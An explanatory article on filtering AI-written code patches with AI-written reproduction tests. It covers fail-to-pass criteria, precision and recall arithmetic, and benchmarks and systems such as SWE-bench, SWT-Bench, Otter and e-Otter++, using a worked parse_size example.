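# Filtering AI-written code patches with AI-written tests: precision, recall and the comparison with manual review

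## What does a generated test tell you about a patch?

Filtering AI-written patches with AI-written tests is a way to decide which of a language model's code changes to trust. It starts from an *issue*, a bug report or feature request for a software project, written in ordinary language. A *coding agent*, a language model that reads, edits and runs code over many steps, proposes a *patch*, a change to the code meant to resolve the issue. At that point nobody has the correct fix to compare the patch with, and usually nobody has a test for the bug either.

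A test is a short program that runs the code on a known input and fails if the result differs from the expected one. Projects keep hundreds or thousands of tests, but typically none of them detects a newly reported bug. *Large Language Models are Few-shot Testers* (Kang, Yoon and Yoo, 2022) cites an analysis of Defects4J, a standard collection of bugs from Java projects, which found that in 96% of cases no test exposed the bug before someone reported it. Developers tend to add a test for the bug later, along with the fix. In 300 open-source Java projects where developers do this, Kang and colleagues found that the tests added in response to issues came to a median of 28% of the size of the current test suite.

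A model can also write the missing test. It uses the issue and the old code to produce a *reproduction test*, which should fail while the bug is present and pass once the bug is fixed. The filter runs this test on the old code, applies the patch, and runs the test again. It keeps the patch only if the test fails the first time and passes the second. The filter relies on tests that a system generates on purpose to judge a finished patch, which *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) treats separately from the checks that agents improvise while they work.

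### Four patches for one bug

Take an invented function that turns a file size, written as text, into a number of bytes:

```python
UNITS = {"B": 1, "KB": 1024, "MB": 1024**2}

def parse_size(text):
    number, unit = text.split()
    return int(number) * UNITS[unit]
```

A user opens an issue: `parse_size("1.5 KB")` raises an error and should return 1536. The cause is that Python's `int()` accepts only whole numbers when it reads text. A model reads the issue and writes this test:

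```python
def test_fractional_size():
    assert parse_size("1.5 KB") == 1536
    with pytest.raises(ValueError, match="could not convert"):
        parse_size("abc KB")
```

The first assertion comes from the issue. The model added the second, which requires nonsense input to raise an error whose message contains "could not convert", the wording used by Python's `float()` function. The user wrote nothing about error messages, so the model in effect guessed how the fix would work. On the old code the test stops at the first assertion, so its failure there doesn't show whether the second is reasonable.

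Now suppose agents propose four patches.

- Patch A changes the last line to `int(float(number) * UNITS[unit])`. It is correct, and it passes.
- Patch B puts a bracket in the wrong place: `int(float(number)) * UNITS[unit]`. The error disappears, but the function rounds 1.5 down to 1 before multiplying and returns 1024. The test fails, as it should.
- Patch C adds a special case for kilobytes and leaves everything else alone. It returns 1536 for "1.5 KB" and passes. "1.5 MB" still raises the old error, so the patch is wrong.
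- Patch D does the same arithmetic as A, but also replaces Python's error message with a clearer one, "not a size: 'abc KB'". It is correct, and the second assertion rejects it.

### The two meanings of "fail-to-pass"

The first half of the filter's condition, failure on the old code, rules out irrelevant tests. A test that `parse_size("2 KB")` returns 2048 passes before and after any sensible patch, so it provides no information about this bug. But a test can also fail for reasons unrelated to the bug. For example, a test with a misspelled import fails on both the old code and any patched version. Kang and colleagues distinguish tests that merely fail on the buggy program from tests that fail because of the reported bug. Their system, Libro, produced at least one failing test for 570 of 750 Defects4J bugs, but reproduced only 251 of the bugs.

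To count the 251 they needed the developers' fix. That is how benchmarks generally grade a test. Mündler, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *SWT-Bench*, a benchmark for reproduction tests, write R for the old codebase and R∘X for the same codebase after patch X. A test s reproduces the issue if exec(s, R) = F and exec(s, R∘X) = P: it fails before the patch and passes after it. In the benchmark, X is the *reference patch*, the fix that the project's developers merged, which the model writing the test does not normally see. (For a set of tests the rule is a little stricter. At least one must go from fail to pass, and none may fail once the patch is in.)

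In real use there is no reference patch. *Otter* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for writing such tests, therefore defines the task's input as the issue description and the old code, without the new code. Mündler and colleagues point out that a system can check only one part of the benchmark's condition in advance, which is that the test fails on the old code. Once the agent has written a candidate patch, the filter can check whether the test goes from failing to passing with that patch instead of the reference patch.

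Fail-to-pass on the reference patch grades the test, on the assumption that the patch is correct. Applying the same formula to a candidate patch grades the patch instead, but then we have to assume that the test is correct.

A test's benchmark result can disagree with its result as a filter. Suppose the developers eventually merge patch A. The generated test is then fail-to-pass on the reference patch and counts as a success in a benchmark, even though as a filter it accepts C and rejects D. Conversely, if the user had left the number 1536 out of the issue, a model might have taken a kilobyte to be 1,000 bytes and asserted 1500. That test fails on both the old code and patch A, but it is fail-to-pass on a candidate patch that also redefines the kilobyte as 1,000 bytes, and the filter's two runs would not reveal the error.

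### Counting the outcomes

Each of the four patches represents one possible outcome. The table adds invented counts for 100 patches that agents might propose across many similar issues.

| | Correct patches | Incorrect patches |
|---|---|---|
| Test passes, filter keeps the patch | 30 (like A) | 15 (like C) |
| Test fails, filter discards the patch | 10 (like D) | 45 (like B) |

The *base rate* is the share of correct patches before filtering, here 40 of 100, or 40%. *Precision* is the share of kept patches that are correct, here 30 of 45, or 67%. *Recall* is the share of correct patches that the filter keeps, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Someone who merges whatever the filter keeps cares mostly about precision, but low recall means the filter discards many correct patches.

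One more rate belongs with these. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of incorrect patches that the filter keeps, 15 of 60, or 25%. Dividing recall by it gives the *likelihood ratio*, here 3, and this is the factor by which filtering multiplies the odds that a patch is correct:

odds after filtering = odds before filtering × (recall ÷ false acceptance rate)

Before filtering, the odds that a patch is correct are 40 to 60. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 3 gives 2 to 1, which is the same 67% precision as before. Suppose a better agent has a base rate of 80%, and the tests pass its correct and incorrect patches at the same rates as before. The odds rise from 4 to 1 to 12 to 1, and precision rises to 92%, although the tests are no better. Precision therefore depends on both the tests and the agent, so it needs to be reported with the base rate. At a likelihood ratio of 1, the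 filter does no better than discarding patches at random. The `parse_size` test has this ratio on its own four patches, since it passes one of the two correct patches and one of the two incorrect ones.

The two kinds of error have no settled names. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) uses "laxity" for C's cell and "rigor" for D's cell. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the same faults in a test "weak specification" and "solution bias".

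### What a pass establishes

When the test passes on patch C, it shows that the patch changed the tested behaviour in the way the test's writer expected. In the environment where the test ran, the old program raised an error on "1.5 KB" and the new one returns 1536. This might satisfy the user who opened the issue, at least for a while.

Correctness is a broader claim than passing a test, because a correct program behaves as intended on every input it is meant to handle. According to *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), whether passing tests shows that a patch is correct depends on which behaviours the tests cover, whether the expected outcomes are valid, and the execution environment. Patch C passes because the test doesn't cover megabytes. The test that asserted 1500 had an invalid expected outcome. More tests would help with C, but they would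 not correct a misreading of the issue if the model repeated it in every test.

A passing reproduction test also doesn't show that the rest of the program still works. To check that, repair systems commonly run *regression tests* alongside the new test. These are existing tests of behaviour that a patch should leave unchanged, such as the check that "2 KB" gives 2048. The system in *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) applies each candidate patch in an isolated copy of the project and runs both its generated reproduction tests and a selection of existing regression tests. This catches a patch that fixes fractions but breaks whole numbers. It misses patch C because regression tests cover only what already worked, and "1.5 MB" raised an error before the patch as well as after it.

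A failure needs the same caution. It shows that the patched program did not meet some assertion, so one has to check which assertion it was. For B it is the one the issue called for, and for D it is one the model made up.

Lu and colleagues document a real case very similar to the invented one. The web server Caddy has a setting, `default_bind`, for the network addresses it listens on. A user who gave several addresses found that the server would not start. A test written by the OpenAI model GPT-5.6-sol failed on the old code and passed on the reference patch. But the test ignored the order of the addresses, which the project's own tests check, so it accepted an incorrect patch. It also required an error when the setting was empty, so it rejected a correct patch. The issue did not specify the order of the addresses or what should happen when the setting was empty.

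Lu and colleagues had collected many other agents' patches for the same issue. The test accepted 49.1% of the correct ones (its recall) and rejected 66.2% of the incorrect ones. Its false acceptance rate is therefore at most 34%, and its likelihood ratio is about 1.5. The test is barely worth running as a filter, even though it counts as a success by the usual benchmark standard.

The Caddy test is not an isolated case. Lu and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model and agent software on the benchmark's 619 tasks. The combination with the best overall score wrote tests that were fail-to-pass on the reference patch in 59.29% of tasks. Its tests also accepted every correct candidate and rejected every incorrect one in only 9.21% of tasks. This second standard is strict, since a task has on average about 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches and the tests must judge all of them correctly. A filter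 can fall well short of it and still be useful. But the gap between the two figures shows how little you can learn about a test from the reference patch alone.

### Where the idea comes from

Patches that pass the tests without being correct were a known problem in program repair long before language models wrote patches. GenProg, a well-known early system, made random edits to a program, guided by test results, until every test passed. Its developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches and introduced a distinction that researchers still use. They called a patch *plausible* if it gives the right outputs on all the test inputs, whether or not it is correct. For 37 of the 55 defects, none of GenProg's patches was even plausible.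 They had been accepted because of errors in the checking scripts, some of which checked only whether the program exited normally. GenProg had a correct patch for 2 defects. Of its 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality.

Smith, Barr and colleagues measured the problem in the same year in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, using a method borrowed from machine learning. They took 998 buggy programs that students had submitted in a first programming course, each with two independent sets of tests. Repair tools built a patch using one set, and the researchers then ran it on the other. Patches often passed the first set but broke behaviour that only the second set covered. This is called *test overfitting*, where a patch passes the tests used to select or revise it but fails other valid tests. Patch C is a small example. Students also overfitted when fixing their own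 programs, and the tools did no worse than the students. Before this work, researchers seldom judged repair systems by actual correctness, according to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020).

Those studies used existing tests, whereas *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) had a language model write them. For a small programming exercise, the model produced many candidate programs and, separately, many tests. CodeT runs every program on every test and groups together the programs that pass exactly the same tests. A group's score is the number of programs times the number of tests they pass, so two programs that pass the same three tests score 6 and beat a lone program that passes four. On HumanEval, a set of 164 exercises, choosing a program from the highest-scoring group raised the share solved at the first attempt from 47.0% to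 65.8%. The method assumes that the model samples programs and tests independently, and that wrong programs rarely agree by chance.

CodeT picks the best of several programs and need not reject any. It also has no old code on which a test could first fail. That requirement came from work on bug reports. Libro prompted Codex, an early OpenAI code model, with a bug report, sampled up to 50 tests, and ran them on the buggy program to see which failed. Kang and colleagues built Libro to save developers work and did not use it to judge patches. Mündler and colleagues combined the two approaches and found that keeping only the fixes that passed tests which had failed on the old code more than doubled a coding agent's precision.

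### How SWE-bench labels a patch

To fill in the table for real patches, we need a way to decide which column each patch belongs in. Most research on coding agents uses SWE-bench or one of its descendants. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built SWE-bench from 2,294 merged pull requests, which are changes that a contributor submitted and the project accepted. The pull requests came from 12 popular Python projects, and each one resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. The code change in each pull request became the reference patch, and the tests became the *hidden tests*, which the model does not see.

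Jimenez and colleagues then ran the tests before and after applying the reference patch and sorted them into lists. FAIL_TO_PASS holds the tests that failed before the patch and passed after it, and every task has at least one. PASS_TO_PASS holds the tests that passed both times, which are used to check for regressions. To grade a model's patch, the benchmark restores the old code, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. The patch counts as correct only if every test on both lists passes. A missing test or a patch that will not apply counts as a failure.

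For `parse_size`, a hidden test that tries "1.5 MB" would put patch C in the column for incorrect patches, where it belongs. Patch D's column would depend on whether the developers had tested the error message. So a study that measures the filter on SWE-bench compares the results of a model's tests with those of the developers' tests. The developers knew the fix when they wrote their tests, but some of their tests also reject correct patches, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents.

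## How can a model write the test before the correct fix exists?

A model that writes a reproduction test for a new issue can confirm that the test fails on the old code. It can't run the test on the correct code, because nobody has written that code yet.

Failure on the old code is easy to get. For the `parse_size` bug, a model might write any of these:

- `from sizes import parse_sizes` misspells the function's name, so Python stops with an import error.
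- `parse_size(1.5, "KB")` passes two arguments to a function that takes one, which is a type error.
- `assert parse_size("1.5 KB") == 1536` stops inside the function, because `int()` cannot read "1.5".
- `assert parse_size("1.5 KB") == 1500` stops at the same place with the same message.

All four tests fail on the old code. The error messages show that one test misspells a name and another passes an extra argument, and neither would pass on any sensible fix. The other two differ only in the number they expect, and the old code fails before either test can check that number. A generator can therefore use the failure log to discard some bad tests, but it has to work out the expected result from the issue and from clues in the code, such as the line that sets a kilobyte to 1024.

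*Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) says that a test should fail "for the right reason". *Issue2Test* (2025), which presents another generator, also aims for a test that fails for the reason given in the issue. Benchmarks check this indirectly, with the reference patch. Here, a test is *valid* if it is fail-to-pass on that patch. As the Caddy test showed, a valid test can still be a poor filter, but an invalid one is usually worse.

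### A repair agent with new instructions

SWT-Bench takes its issues from SWE-bench. Mündler and colleagues dropped 311 of the 2,294 tasks, mainly because the developers' own tests did not run reliably. They ran most of their experiments on a subset of 276 issues, SWT-Bench Lite.

The best generator Mündler and colleagues tried, SWE-agent+, is adapted from SWE-agent, a repair agent that gives a language model a command line and tools for searching, viewing and editing files. To turn it into a test writer, they mostly changed its instructions from solving the issue to writing unit tests that fail now and will pass once someone resolves the issue. The agent explores the project, tries to replicate the bug, adds a test and submits it. The plus sign stands for an added instruction to run the tests before submitting and revise them if they don't fail in the way the issue describes. That instruction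 alone raised the success rate from 15.9% to 18.5%.

With GPT-4, SWE-agent+ wrote a valid test for 19.2% of the issues. Its success rate is slightly lower because success also requires that no test fail after the fix. It wrote a failing test for 46.4% of the issues, but in more than half of those cases a correct fix would not have made the test pass. Libro, adapted to Python, did worse by this measure, with failing tests for 60.1% of issues and valid ones for 15.2%. Many of SWE-agent+'s mistakes were basic, such as getting stuck in loops after malformed edit commands, writing tests with syntax errors, or submitting tests that passed on the old code.

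Mündler and colleagues tested how much not knowing the fix mattered on 172 issues. They used a simpler method, a single GPT-4 prompt containing the issue and some retrieved files, which succeeded on 8.1% of the issues. Adding the reference patch and the files it changed raised this to 10.5%, and adding an *incorrect* patch and its files had the same effect. Telling the model which test file to edit raised it to 15.1%. In 2024, then, GPT-4 struggled more with how a particular project writes and organises its tests than with not knowing the fix.

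### Finding where the test belongs

Otter, from IBM Research, focuses on that problem. It uses a fixed sequence of model calls instead of an agent that chooses its own steps, and ordinary code checks the output of each call.

First, a localizer searches for relevant code. It prompts the model with the issue and a list of the project's test files to get the ten most relevant, and discards any names that don't exist. A second call picks individual test functions. If the model returns a nonexistent file name in this call, Otter substitutes the real name with the closest spelling. The localizer then repeats the process to find the functions that probably contain the bug.

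Next, a planner selects what to read and whether to write a new test or modify an old one. The model proposes a list of actions, Otter checks that the files and functions exist, and the model revises the plan until it marks the plan as satisfactory, for at most five rounds.

Finally, the model writes the complete test function. Otter then uses Flake8, a tool that finds errors in Python code without running it, to spot missing imports. It searches the project for the right module and inserts the import line. This step can't correct the misspelled `parse_sizes`, because the project contains nothing by that name.

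Ahmed and colleagues evaluated Otter on TDD-Bench Verified, a benchmark of 449 issues that they built from the 500-task SWE-bench Verified. With GPT-4o, Otter wrote valid tests for 141 issues (31.4%), at about $0.06 per issue. It wrote valid tests for 110 issues without the planner and 128 without the import repair.

Otter++ writes five tests per issue and submits one. The first comes from Otter itself. The other four skip the planner and show the model both sets of localized code, one of them, or neither, because a wrong guess about the relevant code can mislead the model more than no guess at all. Otter++ then runs all five on the old code. It discards any that pass and sorts the rest by how they fail:

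1. an assertion failed;
2. the test ran but failed in some other way;
3. the test did not run properly, for example because of a syntax error.

It picks from the first non-empty group and breaks ties in favour of the prompt with the most information. This raised the share of issues with a valid test to 37.0%, at a cost of $0.09 per issue.

In later data on e-Otter, a successor that repairs its tests, only 50.4% of the tests that failed on an assertion were valid, compared with 48.9% of those that ran but failed in another way and 9.1% of those that didn't run properly. Most of the benefit of sorting tests by type of failure must therefore come from avoiding those that don't run, since preferring assertion failures to other wrong results makes little difference.

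### Repairing a test from its failure log

e-Otter++ adds three things to Otter: a repair loop, more varied prompts, and a selection step that runs the tests on candidate patches. The repair loop has a second model call, the critic, which reads the failure log and judges whether the test failed for the reason given in the issue. In outline:

```text
repeat at most 10 times:
    log = run(test, old_code)
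    verdict, notes = critic(issue, log)
    if verdict is "fails for the right reason":
        return test
    functions = read(old_code, functions requested in notes)
    test = rewrite(issue, test, log, notes, functions)
return test
```

The notes contain the line that probably caused the wrong failure, the most relevant passage of the issue, and the names of functions to read before the next attempt. In one issue from the astronomy library Astropy, GPT-4o called the common function `ascii.write()` instead of `tbl.write()`. The issue text contained the right call, which is the kind of clue the critic looks for.

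With one test per issue, the loop raised the number of valid tests from 145 to 179 of 449 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 141 to 167 for GPT-4o. When Ahmed and colleagues removed the critic and had GPT-4o revise each test once, the number fell to 132. That is fewer than the 141 Otter produced with no repair, perhaps because the model was now rewriting tests that already worked.

The critic is useful but not very accurate. In this role, GPT-4o approved 176 of Otter's tests, of which 127 were valid, and rejected 14 valid ones. When it read the logs of the developers' own tests, it approved only 321 of 449. Some mistakes are unavoidable, since no log from the old code can show whether the test should assert 1536 or 1500. More rounds don't solve this, as fewer than 2% of the tests that used all ten attempts were valid.

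Varied prompts give the system more tests to choose from. e-Otter++ uses Otter++'s five versions of the context and also has a model rewrite the issue in five ways. The model puts the issue into a standard bug-report format, simplifies it, removes its code snippets, adds a draft test, or adds a draft fix. Removing the code helped with an issue from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The reporter's snippet used NumPy, a library that was not installed in the test environment, so tests that copied the snippet could not run.

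Each issue now has ten tests. With Claude, at least one of the ten was valid for 322 of the 449 issues (71.7%). Sampling ten tests from one prompt with more randomness produced a valid test for fewer issues.

### Choosing a test with imperfect patches

e-Otter++ still has to select one of the ten tests. Selecting at random after repair gives a valid test for about 200 issues, while selecting the test that executes the most changed lines gives one for 213. Counting changed lines requires a patch, and the correct fix doesn't exist yet, so e-Otter++ uses candidate patches from Agentless, a repair system that follows fixed steps instead of letting a model choose its own actions. Agentless generates 40 patches per issue, and e-Otter++ takes the five that occur most often after differences in formatting are removed.

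It runs every test on the old code and on all five patches. If any tests fail on the old code and pass on at least one patch, it keeps only those. It then sorts the remaining tests by type of failure, as Otter++ does, and breaks ties by how many of the changed lines each test executes. Dropping tests this way raised the number of valid selections from 213 to 283 of 449, or 63.0%. The tie-break then adds little, since a random choice among the remaining tests would give about 278.

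This works even though many of the patches are wrong. A test with a misspelled import fails on all five patches, so the selector drops it. A valid test needs only one patch that gets the tested behaviour right, even if that patch is wrong elsewhere. Patch C, which fixes only kilobytes, would be enough to confirm the assertion of 1536. The danger is that a patch and a test may share the same misreading, which is a more serious problem when one model writes both.

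Ahmed and colleagues estimate the cost at $2.75 per issue with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $1.80 with GPT-4o. Tests account for $1.70 and $1.10 of those totals, and patches for the rest. Anyone filtering patches has to pay for them anyway, though the researchers suggest judging patches from a different system than the one that helped choose the test.

### Newer issues and private code

The issues in TDD-Bench Verified are old and come from popular projects, so the models may have seen the fixes in training. Ahmed and colleagues therefore also ran e-Otter++ on 267 issues from SWE-rebench, a collection that draws on 152 mostly less popular projects. These issues all date from 2025, after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training data ended. e-Otter++ produced a valid test for 42.7% of them, compared with 63.0% on TDD-Bench Verified.

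At least one of the ten tests was valid for 59.2% of these issues, down from 71.7%. When there was a valid test, the selector also chose one less often, in 114 of 158 cases (72%) compared with 283 of 322 (88%). Each change explains about half of the overall fall. The candidate patches came from a different source this time, and fewer than 40% were correct on average, which may have hurt selection. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that memorised fixes may explain much of the difference, but the experiment can't separate this from another possibility they raise, that popular projects have better-written issues.

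In *Agentic Bug Reproduction for Effective Automated Program Repair at Google*, Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2025) collected 80 bugs, across seven programming languages, that Google developers had reported and fixed. Their agent can read files, search the code, edit test files and run tests. One Gemini model plans these steps. To make an edit, it describes the change in plain language to a second Gemini model, which Google trained further on its internal code, and the second model writes the test. The agent can take up to 25 steps and must run a test before it stops.

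The agent produced a valid test for 28% of the bugs. An adapted version of Libro, using the same code-writing model, did so for only 10%, mostly because its tests often failed to build and it had no way to recover. These figures come from favorable conditions. Cheng and colleagues ran the agent 20 times per bug, counted a success if any run produced a valid test, and told it which files contained the bug. The agent produced a failing test for 85% of the bugs, but for about two thirds of those, none of its failing tests was valid. Google also used the tests to rank candidate fixes, which is different from filtering.

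### Generation rates in 2026

These rates are all out of date. Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues (2026) published *Multi-SWT-Bench* in September. It contains 1,963 issues in eight programming languages, and they tested current models on 340 of them. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding on 65.3% of the 340 issues under SWT-Bench's stricter rule, which allows no test to fail after the fix. OpenAI's agent Codex with GPT-6 Astra reached 56.5%.

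Most of the older studies used Python. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 82.5% of Python issues and 52.5% of C++ issues. Each language has only 40 to 45 issues, so different results on a few of them would shift these rates noticeably. The success rate on Python was still above the overall average in all 12 combinations of agent and model that Kusama and colleagues tried, which suggests that results from Python alone are too optimistic for other languages.

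The models have also become much better at failing for the right reason:

| Generator | Issues with a failing test | Issues with a valid test | Valid as a share of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libro, GPT-4 (SWT-Bench Lite) | 60.1% | 15.2% | 25% |
| SWE-agent+, GPT-4 (SWT-Bench Lite) | 46.4% | 19.2% | 41% |
| Google's agent, any of 20 runs (internal bugs) | 85% | 28% | 34% |
| e-Otter, GPT-4o, one test (TDD-Bench Verified) | 90.4% | 37.2% | 41% |
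| Codex, GPT-6 Astra (Multi-SWT-Bench subset) | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 (Multi-SWT-Bench subset) | 89.1% | 79.4% | 89% |

The rows use different issues, so small differences mean little, but the jump in the last column is too large for that to explain. Claude Opus 5 wrote at least one valid test for 79.4% of issues, but that total includes 14 percentage points where some other test failed once the fix was applied. SWE-agent+ lost less than one point this way.

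The software around the model matters as much as the model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on 11.8% of issues inside a multilingual version of SWE-agent and on 55.3% inside a version of OpenHands, an agent platform that lets the model run any command and react to the output. The OpenHands setup cost less than two cents per issue. Claude Opus 5 cost $1.15 per issue, still less than the roughly $1.73 that SWE-agent+ cost in 2024.

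The remaining failures often involve conditions that the issue leaves out. An issue in Day.js, a JavaScript date library, included an exact input and expected output, but the bug appears only if the test also fixes the current time and loads certain plugins. In the web framework Express, the agent wrote a test that reproduced a bug and then revised it to satisfy the project's style rules. The revised test no longer exercised the reported behaviour. Kusama and colleagues recommend checking a test again after every revision.

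Leaderboard results for the original SWT-Bench are higher still. In September 2025, LogicStar's *SWT-Bench Verified* (2025) reported 84% on the benchmark's Verified subset, ahead of 75.8% for OpenHands. LogicStar helped develop the benchmark, and its system combines several agents and models that revise code and tests together. On the Lite subset, the leaderboard lists Mistral AI's DevstralTestGen at 89.1%, compared with 52.5% for e-Otter++. DevstralTestGen appears to belong to a separate category for stand-alone scripts, which are easier to write because they don't have to fit into the project's test framework. This difference hardly matters for a filter, since a script can fail and pass as well as a test can, but it matters more if the developers want to keep the test.

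The rates on a company's own code may be lower than 84% or 89%, because these benchmarks consist of Python issues whose fixes have been public for years, and e-Otter++ did worse on newer issues. Lu and colleagues also measured only 59% with their best combination. A separate test generator may become unnecessary. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test* (2026) reports that a repair agent that writes the fix and the test in the same run produces tests for at least as many bugs as a dedicated test agent, without producing fewer plausible fixes.

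### Why the generation rate limits recall

If every test for an issue is invalid, the filter will usually reject even the correct patches. A test that passes on the old code can't meet the filter's condition for any patch. A test that fails on both the old code and the reference patch will usually fail on other correct patches too, because they tend to behave like the reference patch on the tested input.

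Let *v* be the share of correct patches whose issue has a valid test, *a* the share of those patches that pass it, and *b* the share of the other correct patches that pass anyway. Then

recall = *v* × *a* + (1 − *v*) × *b*

With *v* at 60%, *a* at 90% and *b* at 5%, recall is 56%. Even if valid tests never rejected a correct patch, recall would be only 62%.

The last term is small but not zero. Suppose the developers of `parse_size` had merged patch D, which has a clearer error message. The test that requires the words "could not convert" would then fail on the reference patch and count as invalid, even though patch A, which is also correct, would still pass it.

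In 2024, Mündler and colleagues found no sign that *v* is higher than the overall generation rate, as one might expect if an agent that understands an issue well enough to fix it can also test it. SWE-agent fixed 50 of the 276 issues in the Lite subset and wrote successful tests for 44, but only 7 issues were in both groups, compared with about 8 expected by chance. The agent therefore had no successful test of its own for 43 of the 50 fixes.

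The filter's recall fairly closely follows the share of issues for which the model writes at least one valid test. At least one of Otter++'s five tests was valid for 44% of issues, and when Ahmed and colleagues kept any patch that passed at least one of the five, recall was between 30% and 41% for 21 of 22 repair systems. At least one of e-Otter++'s ten tests was valid for 71.7% of issues, and recall on five newer systems ranged from 59% to 73%.

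A system can detect some of these losses in advance. Claude Opus 5 wrote no failing test for 10.9% of the issues in Multi-SWT-Bench's subset, and a system can leave the patches for those issues unfiltered. For another 9.7%, it wrote failing tests, but none were valid. Running the tests on the old code doesn't reveal this problem, so the filter would discard correct patches. For another 14%, it wrote both a valid test and one that still fails after the fix. A filter that requires every test to pass would discard correct patches for these issues too, which limits its recall to about 65%. Requiring only one test to pass raises the limit to about 79%, but also gives wrong patches more chances to pass.

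## How much precision does the filter buy, and how much recall does it cost?

A filter that discards half of the correct patches may still be worth using if nearly everything it keeps is correct. At that recall, its precision depends on what share of the unfiltered patches are correct and how often the tests pass incorrect ones.

Let *p* be the base rate, *a* the recall and *b* the false acceptance rate. (In the formula for recall above, *a* and *b* were pass rates among correct patches only.) Out of *N* patches, *pN* are correct, and the filter keeps *apN* of them. It also keeps *b*(1 − *p*)*N* of the incorrect ones, so

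precision = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Dividing the correct patches kept by the incorrect ones kept gives the odds formula from earlier. With *q* for precision,

*q* / (1 − *q*) = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *a* / *b*

The first factor on the right depends on the coding agent. The second, the likelihood ratio, depends mostly on the tests, though some agents' mistakes are easier to detect than others'. Recall affects precision only through this ratio, so a filter that keeps 10% of correct patches and 1% of incorrect ones reaches the same precision as one that keeps 80% and 8%.

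Filtering experiments usually report the base rate, the recall and the precision after filtering, but leave out *b*. It follows from the other three:

*b* = *a* × *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*) / *q*

For the invented counts in the first table, this gives the correct rate, 0.75 × 40/60 × 15/30 = 25%. The researchers did not report the false acceptance rates and likelihood ratios below, which are all calculated from published, rounded figures.

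The false acceptance rate, *b*, is easy to confuse with the share of kept patches that are incorrect. Wu and colleagues warn against comparing rates with different denominators. They cite a study of 449 issues in which 50 of the 229 patches that passed generated tests failed the hidden ones. That share, 21.8%, is one minus the precision. The false acceptance rate would be the same 50 divided by the number of all incorrect patches, including those the generated tests rejected.

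### Passing every test or passing one

A system that writes several tests for an issue needs a rule for combining their results. It can require a patch to pass all of them, or accept a patch that passes at least one.

Suppose each test passes 75% of correct patches and 25% of incorrect ones, and that the tests are independent, so one test's result on a patch doesn't help predict another's. With *n* tests, the all-pass rule keeps 0.75ⁿ of the correct patches and 0.25ⁿ of the incorrect ones. The any-pass rule discards a patch only if every test fails, so it keeps 1 − 0.25ⁿ of the correct patches and 1 − 0.75ⁿ of the incorrect ones. The first three columns of numbers below show the results.

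| Rule | Recall, independent tests | False acceptance | Likelihood ratio | Recall, dependent tests | False acceptance | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 75% | 25% | 3 | 75% | 25% | 3 |
| All of five | 24% | 0.1% | 243 | 49% | 12.5% | 3.9 |
| At least three of five | 90% | 10% | 8.7 | 82% | 18% | 4.7 |
| Any of five | 99.9% | 76% | 1.3 | 87% | 51% | 1.7 |
| All of ten | 6% | 0.0001% | 59,049 | 40% | 12.5% | 3.2 |
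| Any of ten | over 99.9% | 94% | 1.06 | 87.5% | 60% | 1.5 |

The all-pass rule accepts fewer patches, both correct and incorrect, and the any-pass rule accepts more of both. If the tests are independent and 40% of patches are correct, requiring all five tests to pass gives a precision of 99% but discards three quarters of the correct patches. Accepting patches that pass any of the five keeps almost every correct patch, but precision is only 47%, compared with 40% without a filter.

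Real tests for the same issue are not independent, because the same model wrote them from the same description. The right half of the table assumes that for half of the patches all the tests give the same result, and that for the other half they are independent. Extra tests then help much less. Under the all-pass rule the false acceptance rate can't fall below 12.5%, because that share of the incorrect patches passes every test, however many there are. Going from five tests to ten makes the filter worse, because the extra tests remove almost no more incorrect patches but discard more correct ones. Precision at a 40% base rate falls from 72% to 68%.

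Wu and colleagues point out that, for a fixed set of patches, adding tests that must all pass can only shrink the accepted set or leave it unchanged. Precision can still fall if the patches that drop out are mostly correct.

Published figures for Otter++ and e-Otter++ show how strong the dependence is, at least for whether a test is valid. With GPT-4o, each of the five Otter++ prompts gave a valid test for 24% to 31% of issues. If the five had succeeded independently, at least one test would have been valid for about 78% of issues, but Ahmed and colleagues found a valid one for only 44%. Each of the ten repaired tests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for e-Otter++ was valid for 28% to 43% of issues. If these had been independent, at least one would have been valid for 99% of issues, but the actual figure was 72%. For some issues, every prompt fails, perhaps because the description leaves out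 something the test needs.

### SWE-agent checking its own fixes

In 2024, Mündler and colleagues had SWE-agent write both a fix and a set of tests for each issue. They kept a fix only if every generated test passed after the fix was applied, whether or not the test had passed before. Precision was 47.8% and recall was 20%.

SWE-agent fixed 50 of the 276 issues in the experiment described earlier, a base rate of 18.1%, so the filter more than doubled precision. These figures imply that the filter accepts about 5% of incorrect patches (the false acceptance rate) and that a correct patch is about 4 times as likely to pass as an incorrect one (the likelihood ratio).

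These numbers rest on very few patches. Wu and colleagues note that the raw filtering counts are missing, but they can be estimated. A recall of 20% means about 10 of the 50 correct fixes, and at 47.8% precision the filter must have kept about 21 patches. The only fraction near that size that rounds to 47.8% is 11 out of 23, though it would make recall 22%, so the match isn't perfect. Its 95% confidence interval is about 29% to 67%. The whole interval is above 18%, so the filter very probably helped, but the true likelihood ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 9.

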